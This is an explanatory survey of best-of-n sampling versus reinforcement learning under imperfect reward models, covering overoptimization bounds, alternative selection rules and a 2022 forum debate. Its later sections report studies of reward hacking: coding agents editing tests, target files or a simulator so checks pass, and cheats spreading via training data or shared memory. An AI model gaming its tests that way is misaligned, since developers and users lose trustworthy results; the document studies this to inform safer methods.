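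*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) measured the effect on tasks with known answers. It used Llama 3.2 3B to generate up to 512 answers per question and the OASST reward model to choose among them. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. It fell from 11.5% to 8.5% on the harder problems of MATH-500, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BigBench-Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. With two other small reward models, accuracy on GSM8K also rose and then fell.

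In one of their examples, a question asks for the difference in weight between two people's laundry, which is 100 pounds. A long step-by-step solution that wrongly arrives at 50 pounds ranked at or near the top of 1,000 answers by reward score. On another question, a short, correct answer ranked 976th.

A stronger reward model can remain useful at very large n. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, drew 8,192 answers to each GSM8K question from Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini. Selecting among them with OASST, a 1.4B-parameter reward model, lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with drawing a single answer. Reward models with 2B, 3B and 7B parameters raised it by 4%, 12% and 13%. The drop with OASST shows that its errors depend on answer quality, because independent errors would at worst return accuracy to the single-answer level.

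An informal experiment posted to an online forum in 2024 found the same pattern with classifiers trained to recognize reasoning that leads to correct answers. On problems from the MATH dataset, the share of correct answers often rose and then fell as n increased.

The experiment also simulated an adversarial reward model by combining the classifier's score with a small penalty for reasoning that a stronger model rated correct. The penalty mainly decided near-ties. Correctness dropped a lot before the selected answers' scores on the original classifier fell noticeably. The post warns that this setup is not a realistic model of training, but the result shows that a reward model can cause wrong answers to be selected while its usual scores look normal.

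### Is best-of-n a bad way to use a flawed reward model?

Huang and colleagues studied how much quality best-of-n can lose in the worst case. They compare it with any better policy one might hope to match. Two quantities determine the guarantee:

- **ε**, the reward model's typical error, is the square root of its average squared error on the base policy's answers.
- **C**, the coverage coefficient, is the average, over the better policy's answers, of each answer's probability under that policy divided by its probability under the base policy. A low C means the base policy already writes good answers fairly often.

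Leaving out constants and a logarithm, and with rewards between 0 and 1, best-of-n falls short of the better policy by at most

C/n + ε√n.

The first term is the risk of not drawing a good enough answer, which shrinks as n grows. The second is the risk of drawing an overrated one, which grows with n because a reward model with a small average error can still be far off on rare answers, and more samples make drawing one more likely. For example, if a reward model overrated one answer in 2,500 by half a point and scored the rest exactly, its typical error would be only 0.01, but best-of-2,500 would have a 63% chance of drawing at least one overrated answer.

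With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is smallest at n = 160, where it is 0.19. Making the reward model ten times as accurate raises the best n to about 740 and lowers the bound to 0.04. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall below about √C × ε, which is 0.03 in the first case and 0.003 in the second. They also prove that best-of-n cannot always come close to this limit, even with the ideal n, and propose a method that can.

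*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, which Adam Block also co-wrote, disputes how much this matters in practice. Its proof, mentioned earlier, shows that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The proof uses win rate instead of average reward and measures the reward model's error by the share of answer pairs it orders wrongly.

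The choice of objective matters because a few rare answers can greatly change average reward while barely changing win rate. Suppose the base policy's answers are all worth 1 point, and a second policy is the same except that 1% of its answers are worth 100 points. The second policy's average reward is 1.99, almost double the base policy's, but its win rate against the base policy is only 50.5%, up from 50%. Huang and colleagues' worst cases rely on rare answers with large differences in reward. Best-of-n may handle those answers badly without losing many comparisons.

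Neither objective is right for every use. Win rate suits chat assistants, where people choose between answers and quality has no natural unit. It is a poor measure when a rare answer could do serious harm, since a disaster counts as only one lost comparison. If answers are either right or wrong, the two measures agree. In their analysis, Huang and colleagues also find that best-of-n is close to optimal in that case if n is well chosen, which may be why their alternative rarely beat it clearly in experiments.

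In both analyses, too large an n can lead to reward hacking. The win-rate guarantee includes a loss of roughly n times the share of misordered pairs. The ordinary reward models in Razin and colleagues' experiments misordered at least a third of the pairs of the policy's own responses, so the guarantee would be almost meaningless at n = 3. Best-of-n often works at much larger n because the guarantee assumes the worst case, where all the errors are at the top of the ranking, and real errors are not all concentrated there.

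### Choosing less greedily

Several remedies keep the large pool of samples but don't always return the top-scoring one. Soft best-of-n is the simplest:

1. Draw n answers and score them.
2. Give each answer a weight of exp(score/T), where T is a temperature.
3. Return one answer at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

A temperature T near zero gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very high one gives a random answer from the base policy. Aminian and colleagues derive the selection rule by maximizing the average score plus a bonus for randomness in the choice. They show that if scores are first converted to percentiles between 0 and 1, the KL divergence from the base policy stays below 1/T nats for any n. They find that this smoothing helps most when the reward model is poor.

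Converting scores to percentiles can limit the effect of rare large errors. In the earlier example, an overrated answer gets a bonus of 100 points. With raw scores and T = 1, soft best-of-n would be e^100 times as likely to choose that answer as an equally good one without the bonus, so it would choose almost exactly as best-of-n does. The two answers' percentiles may differ by very little.

*Inference-time pessimism*, Huang and colleagues' alternative, limits the influence of high scores in a different way:

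1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Find the cutoff c at which the average of max(0, score − c)/β over the pool equals 1. The parameter β controls how cautious the method is.
3. Use max(0, score − c)/β as each answer's weight, so that answers below the cutoff get zero.
4. Go through a set of sampled answers, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted. If none is accepted, return one more answer from the base policy.

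The weight grows in proportion to the score rather than exponentially, so it cannot exceed roughly the maximum reward divided by β. A rare, overrated answer is therefore still unlikely to be chosen, even from a very large pool. Huang and colleagues prove that, with the right β, this method achieves the best possible guarantee on average reward, and that the guarantee does not weaken as N grows.

The win-rate paper has an even simpler remedy, which is to draw N answers and return one at random from the N/M with the highest scores. With M = 16, that means choosing from the top 4 of 64 or the top 100 of 1,600. Drawing more samples identifies the top sixteenth more precisely without limiting the choice to more extreme scores.

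The table applies each rule to the four crow answers.

| Sampled answer | Score | Best-of-4 | Soft, T = 0.5 | Pessimism, β = 0.25 | Random from the top half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: feed them daily at one spot | 1.4 | 100% | 67.5% | 75% | 50% |
| D: peanuts every morning | 0.9 | 0% | 24.8% | 25% | 50% |
| A: leave some food outside | 0.2 | 0% | 6.1% | 0% | 0% |
| C: crows cannot learn this | −0.5 | 0% | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |

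All three alternatives do worse than best-of-4 here because the scores are right and B is the best answer. They do better when the pool is large and the highest scores include errors. In the example with rare large errors, choosing at random from the top 64th of a pool of 10,000 gives an average true quality of about 2.4, compared with 2.2 for best-of-64 and 0 for best-of-10,000. But with M = 1,000, the method would choose almost entirely from the overrated answers and gain almost nothing.

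In Huang and colleagues' GSM8K test with the OASST reward model, pessimism raised accuracy 0.9% above the base level, while best-of-8,192 lowered it by 5.6%. With the two largest reward models, best-of-n was slightly more accurate than pessimism, but the difference was within the margin of error. The win-rate paper also proves that pessimism can be arbitrarily worse than the paper's own rule when the goal is win rate. It still predicts that plain best-of-n will remain the usual choice when developers can tune n.

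### Finding the peak

Another approach is to find the value of n at which true quality peaks. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, developed an algorithm called HedgeTune for this. For best-of-n, it has four steps:

1. Collect a set of answers with both a proxy score and a true score, which may come from an answer key, a stronger judge or people.
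2. Convert the proxy scores to percentiles u between 0 and 1.
3. Find the n at which the average of (true score) × (1 + n log u) × u^(n−1) over all percentiles is zero.
4. Round the result to a whole number.

The expression in step 3 is the slope of average true quality with respect to n. It gives positive weight to answers above the percentile e^(−1/n) and negative weight to those below, because a slightly larger n shifts probability from the lower answers to the higher ones. At n = 64, the dividing line is the 98.4th percentile. When average true quality is at its peak, this shift brings no net gain.

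HedgeTune relies on average true quality having only one peak as n increases. Khalaf and colleagues state as a theorem that there is at most one peak or trough for any bounded true reward, but the theorem needs a further condition. Suppose true quality is 1 for answers between the 90th and 95th percentiles of proxy reward and between the 99.9th and 99.95th, and 0 for all others. Best-of-n then averages 0.27 at n = 13, 0.05 at n = 100 and 0.25 at n = 1,400. A single peak is guaranteed if true quality rises and then falls only once as the proxy percentile increases. That pattern is plausible for an average over many questions but less so for a single question, such as the riddle about the sponge and the pothole.

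The same algorithm can tune the temperature in soft best-of-n. It can also tune *Best-of-Poisson*, a method that Khalaf and colleagues introduce:

1. Draw a random whole number from a Poisson distribution with average μ, and add 1.
2. Draw that many answers and return the one with the highest score.

Best-of-Poisson, which varies the number of samples, produces a policy almost identical to the exponentially tilted policy, the ideal result of KL-penalized training. If the scores are evenly distributed, the two policies' KL divergences from the base policy differ by less than 0.007 nats at equal average score. A developer can therefore use Best-of-Poisson to see what different KL penalties would do without training a policy for each one. It does not prevent overoptimization by itself, because true quality still rises and then falls as its parameter μ increases, much as it does with n.

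Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and altered the proxy so that it ranked only the top few percent of answers in reverse order. Even when just the top 5% were affected, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n for n of 50 or more. They also tested small proxy reward models trained on a larger model's labels, some with a quarter of the labels reversed. Tuning found the setting where true reward peaked, if there was such a peak, but the unmodified base policy was best when a proxy conflicted with true quality throughout.

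### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

The methods above treat all high-scoring answers alike, whether or not the score deserves trust. Yu and colleagues argue that this makes inference-time pessimism too conservative, because it holds back good unusual answers along with overrated ones. Their method, called *caution*, lowers the scores of individual answers that look unfamiliar:

1. Sample ordinary answers from the policy. These need no labels.
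2. Run them through the reward model and record its internal features at a chosen layer.
3. Train a small second network to predict those features.
4. For each new answer, measure how wrong the prediction is. A large error suggests an answer unlike those in step 1.
5. Subtract a multiple of that error from the reward score, and return the answer with the highest result.

Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on GSM8K problems, so the other two tests show how well it transfers. The table gives accuracy at n = 512.

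| Test | Reward score alone | Score minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty limits the damage from a bad reward model, but on the two unfamiliar tests, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best.

Larger predictors reproduced the reward model's features about twice as well but led to somewhat lower final accuracy on GSM8K, probably because they also predicted the features of unfamiliar answers well. Predicting the features of a randomly initialized network worked much worse than predicting the reward model's.

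Some of the gain may come from formatting. The overrated laundry solution also lacked the required answer format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. The correct answer that the reward model had ranked 976th followed the format and moved up to first. Caution may be less effective against overrated answers that look ordinary.

Conservative ensembles, described earlier, apply the same principle but use disagreement between reward models as the warning sign. Caution needs only one reward model and one small extra network.

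### What each method needs to know

All these methods replace the choice of n with another choice or add one to it.

| Method | What to choose | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | n | True quality of the winners at several values of n |
| Soft best-of-n | n and the temperature | True quality at several temperatures |
| Best-of-Poisson | the average number of samples | True quality at several averages |
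| HedgeTune | nothing, once the selection method is fixed | Answers with both proxy and true scores |
| Inference-time pessimism | β, with N as large as the budget allows | The reward model's error and the base policy's coverage, or true scores for tuning β |
| Random choice from the top N/M | M, with N as large as the budget allows | The share of misordered pairs and the base policy's coverage, or true scores for tuning M |
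| Caution | the strength of the penalty | Unlabeled answers for training the predictor, and true scores for tuning the penalty |

In practice, developers don't know the coverage coefficient or the reward model's error on a new question, so they have to tune these settings on examples whose true quality they can measure. Pessimism, random choice from the top and, to some extent, caution reduce the harm from choosing the wrong number of samples. On GSM8K, caution worked about equally well with penalty strengths from 0.6 to 0.8, and accuracy at n = 512 stayed within about two points of its peak.

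The tuned settings also depend on the questions used to find them. In Yu and colleagues' tests, by n = 512 the same policy and reward model had lost about a tenth of their peak accuracy on GSM8K and nine-tenths on BigBench-Hard. An n chosen on GSM8K's school math problems could therefore be far too large for other tasks.

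## Is selecting outputs safer than training on the same reward?

Best-of-n returns only answers sampled from the base policy, for any n. It leaves the weights unchanged and makes no answer more than n times as likely as before. PPO has none of these limits, which is the main reason to think selection is safer when the reward model has unknown faults.

### An exploit that appears once in a million answers

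Suppose a trick always earns the reward model's highest score, whatever the question, and the base policy uses it in one answer per million. Best-of-64 returns an answer with the trick at most 64 times in a million. n would have to be about 690,000 for a 50% chance of returning one.

PPO can reinforce the trick the first time the policy produces it. Stiennon and colleagues trained their summarizers with a million practice answers, and a million draws from the base policy have a 63% chance of including the trick at least once. Suppose each appearance leads to an update that doubles the trick's probability (an invented rate). The first appearance takes a million answers on average, the second another 500,000, the third another 250,000, and so on. After about 20 doublings and two million answers, the policy uses the trick almost every time. The change would look sudden because the last ten doublings,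 from 0.1% to nearly 100%, take only about 2,000 answers.

A policy that always uses the trick has a KL divergence of log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, from the base policy. WebGPT's 175B PPO policy ended about 12 nats away, a distance that would allow a policy to use such a trick 89% of the time.

Selection is also easier to undo. If developers find a flaw in the reward model and replace it, best-of-n immediately stops selecting outputs that exploit the flaw, whereas a PPO policy keeps producing them until developers retrain it.

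Best-of-n sampling protects only against reward model faults that the base policy rarely triggers. If 1 in 100 of the base policy's answers is of a kind that the reward model overrates, a set of 64 samples has a 47% chance of including at least one.

### The 2022 Alignment Forum exchange

Researchers argued about this question on the AI Alignment Forum in December 2022. In *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*, Buck Shlegeris (2022) wrote that RLHF did not seem worse to him than other ways of making a model helpful, such as filtering its outputs.

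The commenter davidad disagreed. Human raters make systematic mistakes, such as preferring an impressive made-up answer to "I don't know". In ordinary text, however, answers that look well reasoned also tend to be coherent and consistent with known facts. A model trained to predict text preserves some of that correlation. Davidad argued that reinforcement learning breaks the correlation by optimizing for appearance, while filtering finished answers preserves it.

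Erik Jenner illustrated the point with two positively correlated quantities, X and Y, that follow a joint bell curve. Think of X as human approval and Y as usefulness. One could draw 1,000 pairs and keep the one with the highest X, which would probably have a high Y too. Or one could change the distribution so that a single draw typically has an equally high X. If the change raises only X, then Y doesn't improve at all. With an assumed correlation of 0.8, the example works out as follows, in standard deviations:

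| Method | Average X | Average Y | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.59 | 5.9 |
| Retraining that raises X alone | 3.24 | 0 | 14.6 |
| Retraining that raises X and Y together | 3.24 | 2.59 | 5.3 |

Raising X alone requires almost three times as much KL divergence as raising both. A KL penalty therefore favors the third row, and the exponentially tilted policy matches that row here. Shlegeris had argued more generally that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty pushes the model toward a reweighted version of the base policy, and he saw no reason for that to break correlations more than best-of-n does. He was not fully satisfied with an argument that relied on the penalty. Jenner was unsure what kinds of changes RLHF makes in practice.

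Sam Marks, working with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, described a case in which training does worse than selection. A model mixes the outputs of three modules, using weights that add up to 1. One module contributes to both truth and persuasiveness, one only to truth and one only to persuasiveness. The reward measures persuasiveness alone. Suppose the weights start equal and the modules score 1, 1 and 2 on average for the qualities they affect. The model's answers then average 1 for persuasiveness and 0.67 for truth. Reinforcement learning puts all the weight on the third module, which raises persuasiveness to 2 and lowers truth to 0. If each module's output has a standard deviation of 1, best-of-36 also reaches a persuasiveness of about 2, but it raises truth to 1.17.

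Paul Christiano replied that the result depends on the model being unable to learn to produce the answers that filtering would select. He wrote that, with a KL penalty, only such a limit could cause the mismatch. Marks also doubted that his example explains the overoptimization seen in practice, because best-of-n overoptimizes too, which the example doesn't reproduce.

Another commenter, LawrenceC, gave an example in which selection handles a huge reward error better than training does. A million ordinary sentences have rewards spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one adversarial sentence has a reward of 100,000. Choosing at random among the sentences that score above 99 returns the adversarial one about once in 10,000 times. KL-penalized training has no good value of the penalty coefficient β for this case. If all the sentences start out equally likely, the optimal policy returns the adversarial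 one more than half the time unless β is above about 7,200. With β that high, the best ordinary sentence is only 1.4% more likely than the worst.

LawrenceC did not accept that selection is safer just because it avoids improbable answers. Reinforcement learning often finds sentences that the base policy would write less than once in e^30 (about ten trillion) attempts. Nobody draws that many samples, but LawrenceC argued that picking the best of them would not clearly be safe either. Jenner had similarly suggested that selection may seem safer only because nobody selects hard enough to match a fine-tuned model's ratings. Rohin Shah expected selection to have more trouble with extreme answers, because it can raise the score only by finding more extreme samples, whereas training can change how the model produces its answers.

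Shlegeris also cited Gao and colleagues' finding that the two methods have a similar relationship between proxy and gold reward, though he doubted that this was much evidence about the long term. Davidad thought that the comparison missed the more important gap, between the rater's click and the verdict that a whole research group would reach with unlimited time and assistance to consider one answer. Gao and colleagues' experiments concern the gap between the learned score and the rater's click.

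Selection offers little protection against that gap. If 10% of the base policy's answers persuade raters but would fail a careful investigation, 64 samples have a 99.9% chance of including at least one such answer. Any method that relies on the raters' approval will then favor it.

### What should "optimization pressure" mean?

Arguments about which method optimizes harder are difficult to settle because people use "optimization pressure" to mean different quantities. Aouad and colleagues measure it by the KL budget, but training can use almost all of that budget to make a single answer more likely. With the same KL budget as best-of-64 (3.17 nats), a trained policy could use the one-in-a-million trick 27% of the time.

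The gain in proxy reward is a fairer basis for comparing the two methods' effects on quality, because both methods optimize that reward. But it doesn't show how a method achieved the gain. In Jenner's example, all three methods raise approval equally, but one leaves usefulness unchanged.

The number of samples, n, is exact and easy to report, but PPO has no agreed equivalent. WebGPT's PPO policy roughly matches best-of-4 when compared by estimated human preference, but best-of-440,000 when compared by KL divergence. The effect of n also depends on how varied the policy's answers are.

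A fourth possibility is to measure how far the search goes beyond what the base policy would plausibly write, using the largest factor by which any answer's probability increases. In the Forum exchange, LawrenceC connected best-of-n with *quantilizers*, Jessica Taylor's design for limited optimization. A quantilizer picks at random from a top fraction of the base policy's answers. If the fraction is 1/64, no answer becomes more than 64 times as likely, so the expected harm is at most 64 times the base policy's. Best-of-64 has the same guarantee, which holds for any kind of harm, even one nobody has thought of.

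This measure doesn't account for whether the newly likely answers are good. A correct proof that the base policy writes once in a billion attempts would need a larger increase in probability than the trick to become common. The factor is also hard to estimate for a trained policy, because the answer whose probability grew most may never appear in testing. For rare, severe failures it is still the most useful of the four measures, because it limits how common any bad answer can become. The number of samples sets the same limit, but only for best-of-n. A KL budget can leave a much looser limit, such as the 27% above, and the gain in proxy reward sets no limit.

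### How much does staying close to a trusted model protect?

A forum post, *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base*, discusses why language models seldom find the disastrous solutions that worried earlier AI researchers. It gives the example of an imaginary device that makes a desired outcome more likely. When someone asks the device to get their mother out of a burning building, the building explodes and throws her body clear.

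The post suggests that modern training methods make such surprises less likely because they limit how much the probabilities of actions change. A model trained this way should rarely try something as strange as an explosion unless similar actions have already worked. The post adds that limiting changes in outcomes would be better, since a small change in behavior can have large consequences.

A reply to the post argues that the KL penalty works mostly at the level of sentences. It keeps the model from writing gibberish but does little to restrict its long-term plans. The model could still write long, natural paragraphs that lead to blatant reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing the intended task.

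Suppose the base model, used as a coding agent, edits the tests instead of fixing the program in 1% of attempts. Raising that rate to 90% requires a KL divergence of only 3.8 nats from the base model, however much damage the edits do. Once the agent starts editing the tests, the rest of its output can follow the base model's distribution for that situation exactly, which adds no divergence.

Reinforcement learning may stay fairly close to the original model even without a KL penalty. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026) found that, among the many policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find those with low KL divergence from the starting model. It also preserved existing abilities better than supervised fine-tuning did. But the nearest high-scoring policy can be one that cheats. If a model solves a hard problem honestly once in 1,000 attempts and cheats once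 in 100, a policy that always cheats is 4.6 nats from the original model, compared with 6.9 for one that always solves the problem honestly.

### Outcomes that nobody thought to rule out

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an agent with no limit on how hard it optimizes, whose reward depends only on outcomes and not on how it achieves them. In the paper's example, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulation tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, which reduces outages but risks a catastrophic blackout, and it changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

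The paper calls a result catastrophic if its value falls below a chosen threshold between two reference points. The first is the value of behavior that reflects no knowledge of the world or of people's wishes. For example, a robot with random settings falls over and does little harm. The second is the value of skillfully pursuing a random goal, which is much worse because the agent may rearrange the world to achieve it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) instead uses the value with no agent deployed as the first reference point, and interprets catastrophe as the agent undoing the benefits of past human activity.

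Their main theorem concerns how much the proxy reward must reveal about what people want. For a perfect optimizer to stay above the threshold, this information must be at least

D / a bits.

Here a is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable single outcome, averaged over possible environments. D measures the gap between the threshold and the value of pursuing a random goal. If the threshold is 0.5 and the random-goal term is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If a is also one in a billion, the designers need about four billion bits. WebGPT's 16,000 comparisons, with three possible verdicts each, contain at most about 25,000 bits.

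These numbers are illustrative. The theorem assumes that learning one outcome's value reveals nothing about any other's. A second version allows groups of outcomes with the same value, but real reward models generalize in more complicated ways. The theorem also assumes that the agent finds the best possible policy for the proxy reward, which best-of-64 does not come close to doing.

Marklund and colleagues' second result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, covers weaker optimization. The agent maximizes λ times the proxy reward, minus the KL divergence from a reference policy. They call λ the optimization pressure, and it corresponds to 1/β in PPO's objective. They prove, under a mild condition, that some proxy reward and some λ above zero give better results than the uninformed starting point, however little information the designers provide. But λ is another imperfect measure of pressure,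 because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling λ.

Goldilocks' Law is a reason to limit optimization, but not to prefer selection over training. The paper lists early stopping and staying close to a base policy as ways to limit capabilities, and PPO can use both. The theorem's reference policy is safe because it lacks knowledge, but a modern language model contains a great deal of it, so even a few samples could include a competent plan that does serious harm.

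### Cheating that models learn during training

Experiments show that reinforcement learning can make rare cheating common. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs of Qwen3 models (0.6B and 4B parameters) on LeetCode problems, in environments with known loopholes. They recorded the first step at which the models cheated in at least half of the sampled answers.

The initial rate of cheating did not determine when this happened. Some models that cheated more at the start took much longer to reach the halfway point, while others that hardly cheated at first found the loophole and soon relied on it. Even for the same starting model, the timing depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem. A best-of-n test on the starting model would therefore be a poor guide to when training goes wrong.

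*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an arithmetic game in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the problem file and the file that tests its solution. Training rewards it for passing the test, while a separate check, not used in training, shows whether it solved the original problem.

Two of the eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, eventually cheated in about 60% of its answers by changing the target to a number it could reach.

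With this pass-or-fail reward, how often selection returns a cheat would depend on whether the starting model can solve the problem honestly. Suppose it does so in half its attempts and cheats in one per 1,000. Both kinds of answer pass, so best-of-n doesn't favor the cheat and returns it about 0.2% of the time, however large n is. Training can lead to much more cheating, and Khalifa and colleagues saw some models abandon correct solutions in favor of it. But if the model can't solve the problem honestly and still cheats in one attempt per 1,000, only the cheats pass, and best-of-3,200 would return one about 96% of the time.

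Models trained to cheat on the arithmetic game also cheated on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Best-of-n doesn't change the model's weights, so using it on one task cannot make the model cheat on another.

Best-of-n sampling could match some of the increases in exploit rate seen with reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, reports exploit rates on a tool-use benchmark of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a related model tuned with reinforcement learning. If an exploit always received the top score, best-of-25 sampling from DeepSeek-V3 would return one about 14% of the time. The survey treats the comparison between the two models only as suggestive evidence about the effect of training.

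### When selected answers become training data

The n-fold limit covers a single round of selection. If developers fine-tune a model to imitate best-of-64 and then repeat the process, the limit grows 64-fold with each round. For the one-in-a-million trick, assuming perfect imitation, the results are:

| Rounds of best-of-64 | Share of answers that use the trick |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0064% |
| 2 | 0.41% |
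| 3 | 23% |
| 4 | almost 100% |

Whether a limited dataset contains the trick depends on luck. A set of 15,000 best-of-64 answers has about a 62% chance of containing it, roughly the same as PPO's chance of sampling it in a million training answers.

Khalifa and colleagues' experiments show that even a small amount of contamination in training data can matter. They collected about 16,000 solutions to the arithmetic game from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these were cheats, which the filter could not remove because it used the same flawed reward. They then fine-tuned models on the remaining solutions, choosing models that had not learned to cheat when trained with reinforcement learning alone.

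The fine-tuned models hardly cheated at first. During the reinforcement learning that followed, several began to exploit the loophole within 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating in 96% of its answers. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero, so the effect depends on the model. In a further test on three small models, a higher share of cheating examples in a fixed set of 2,000 led to earlier cheating.

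The solutions came from a different, stronger model, so this was not best-of-n distillation. But any pipeline that fine-tunes on high-scoring answers has the same weakness unless someone also checks the answers by a method that doesn't rely on the reward.

### Agents whose rejected attempts still have effects

When a model only writes text, its rejected answers do no harm. An agent that sends emails or changes files has already acted by the time the reward model scores its attempt. If one attempt in 1,000 does something harmful, there is a 6% chance that at least one of 64 attempts will, even if the reward model never selects a harmful attempt. WebGPT largely avoided this problem because its browser was for searching and reading.

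Developers can run the attempts in isolated copies of the environment, provided the isolation holds. They can also have the agent propose several plans and carry out only the highest-scoring one. But then the reward model must score each plan before its outcome is known, so best-of-n loses the benefit of hindsight it had in WebGPT.

The n-fold limit also assumes that the attempts are independent. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of Wordle in a row, kept a memory between games, and could cheat by finding the hidden solution. They often needed several games to discover the cheat, but after using it once they almost always used it again. Suppose each of 64 attempts has a 1% chance of discovering a trick, and once one does, every later attempt repeats it. On average, 27% of the attempts would use the trick, compared with 1% if they shared no memory. A shared memory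 can therefore make a rare trick more common even though the weights never change.
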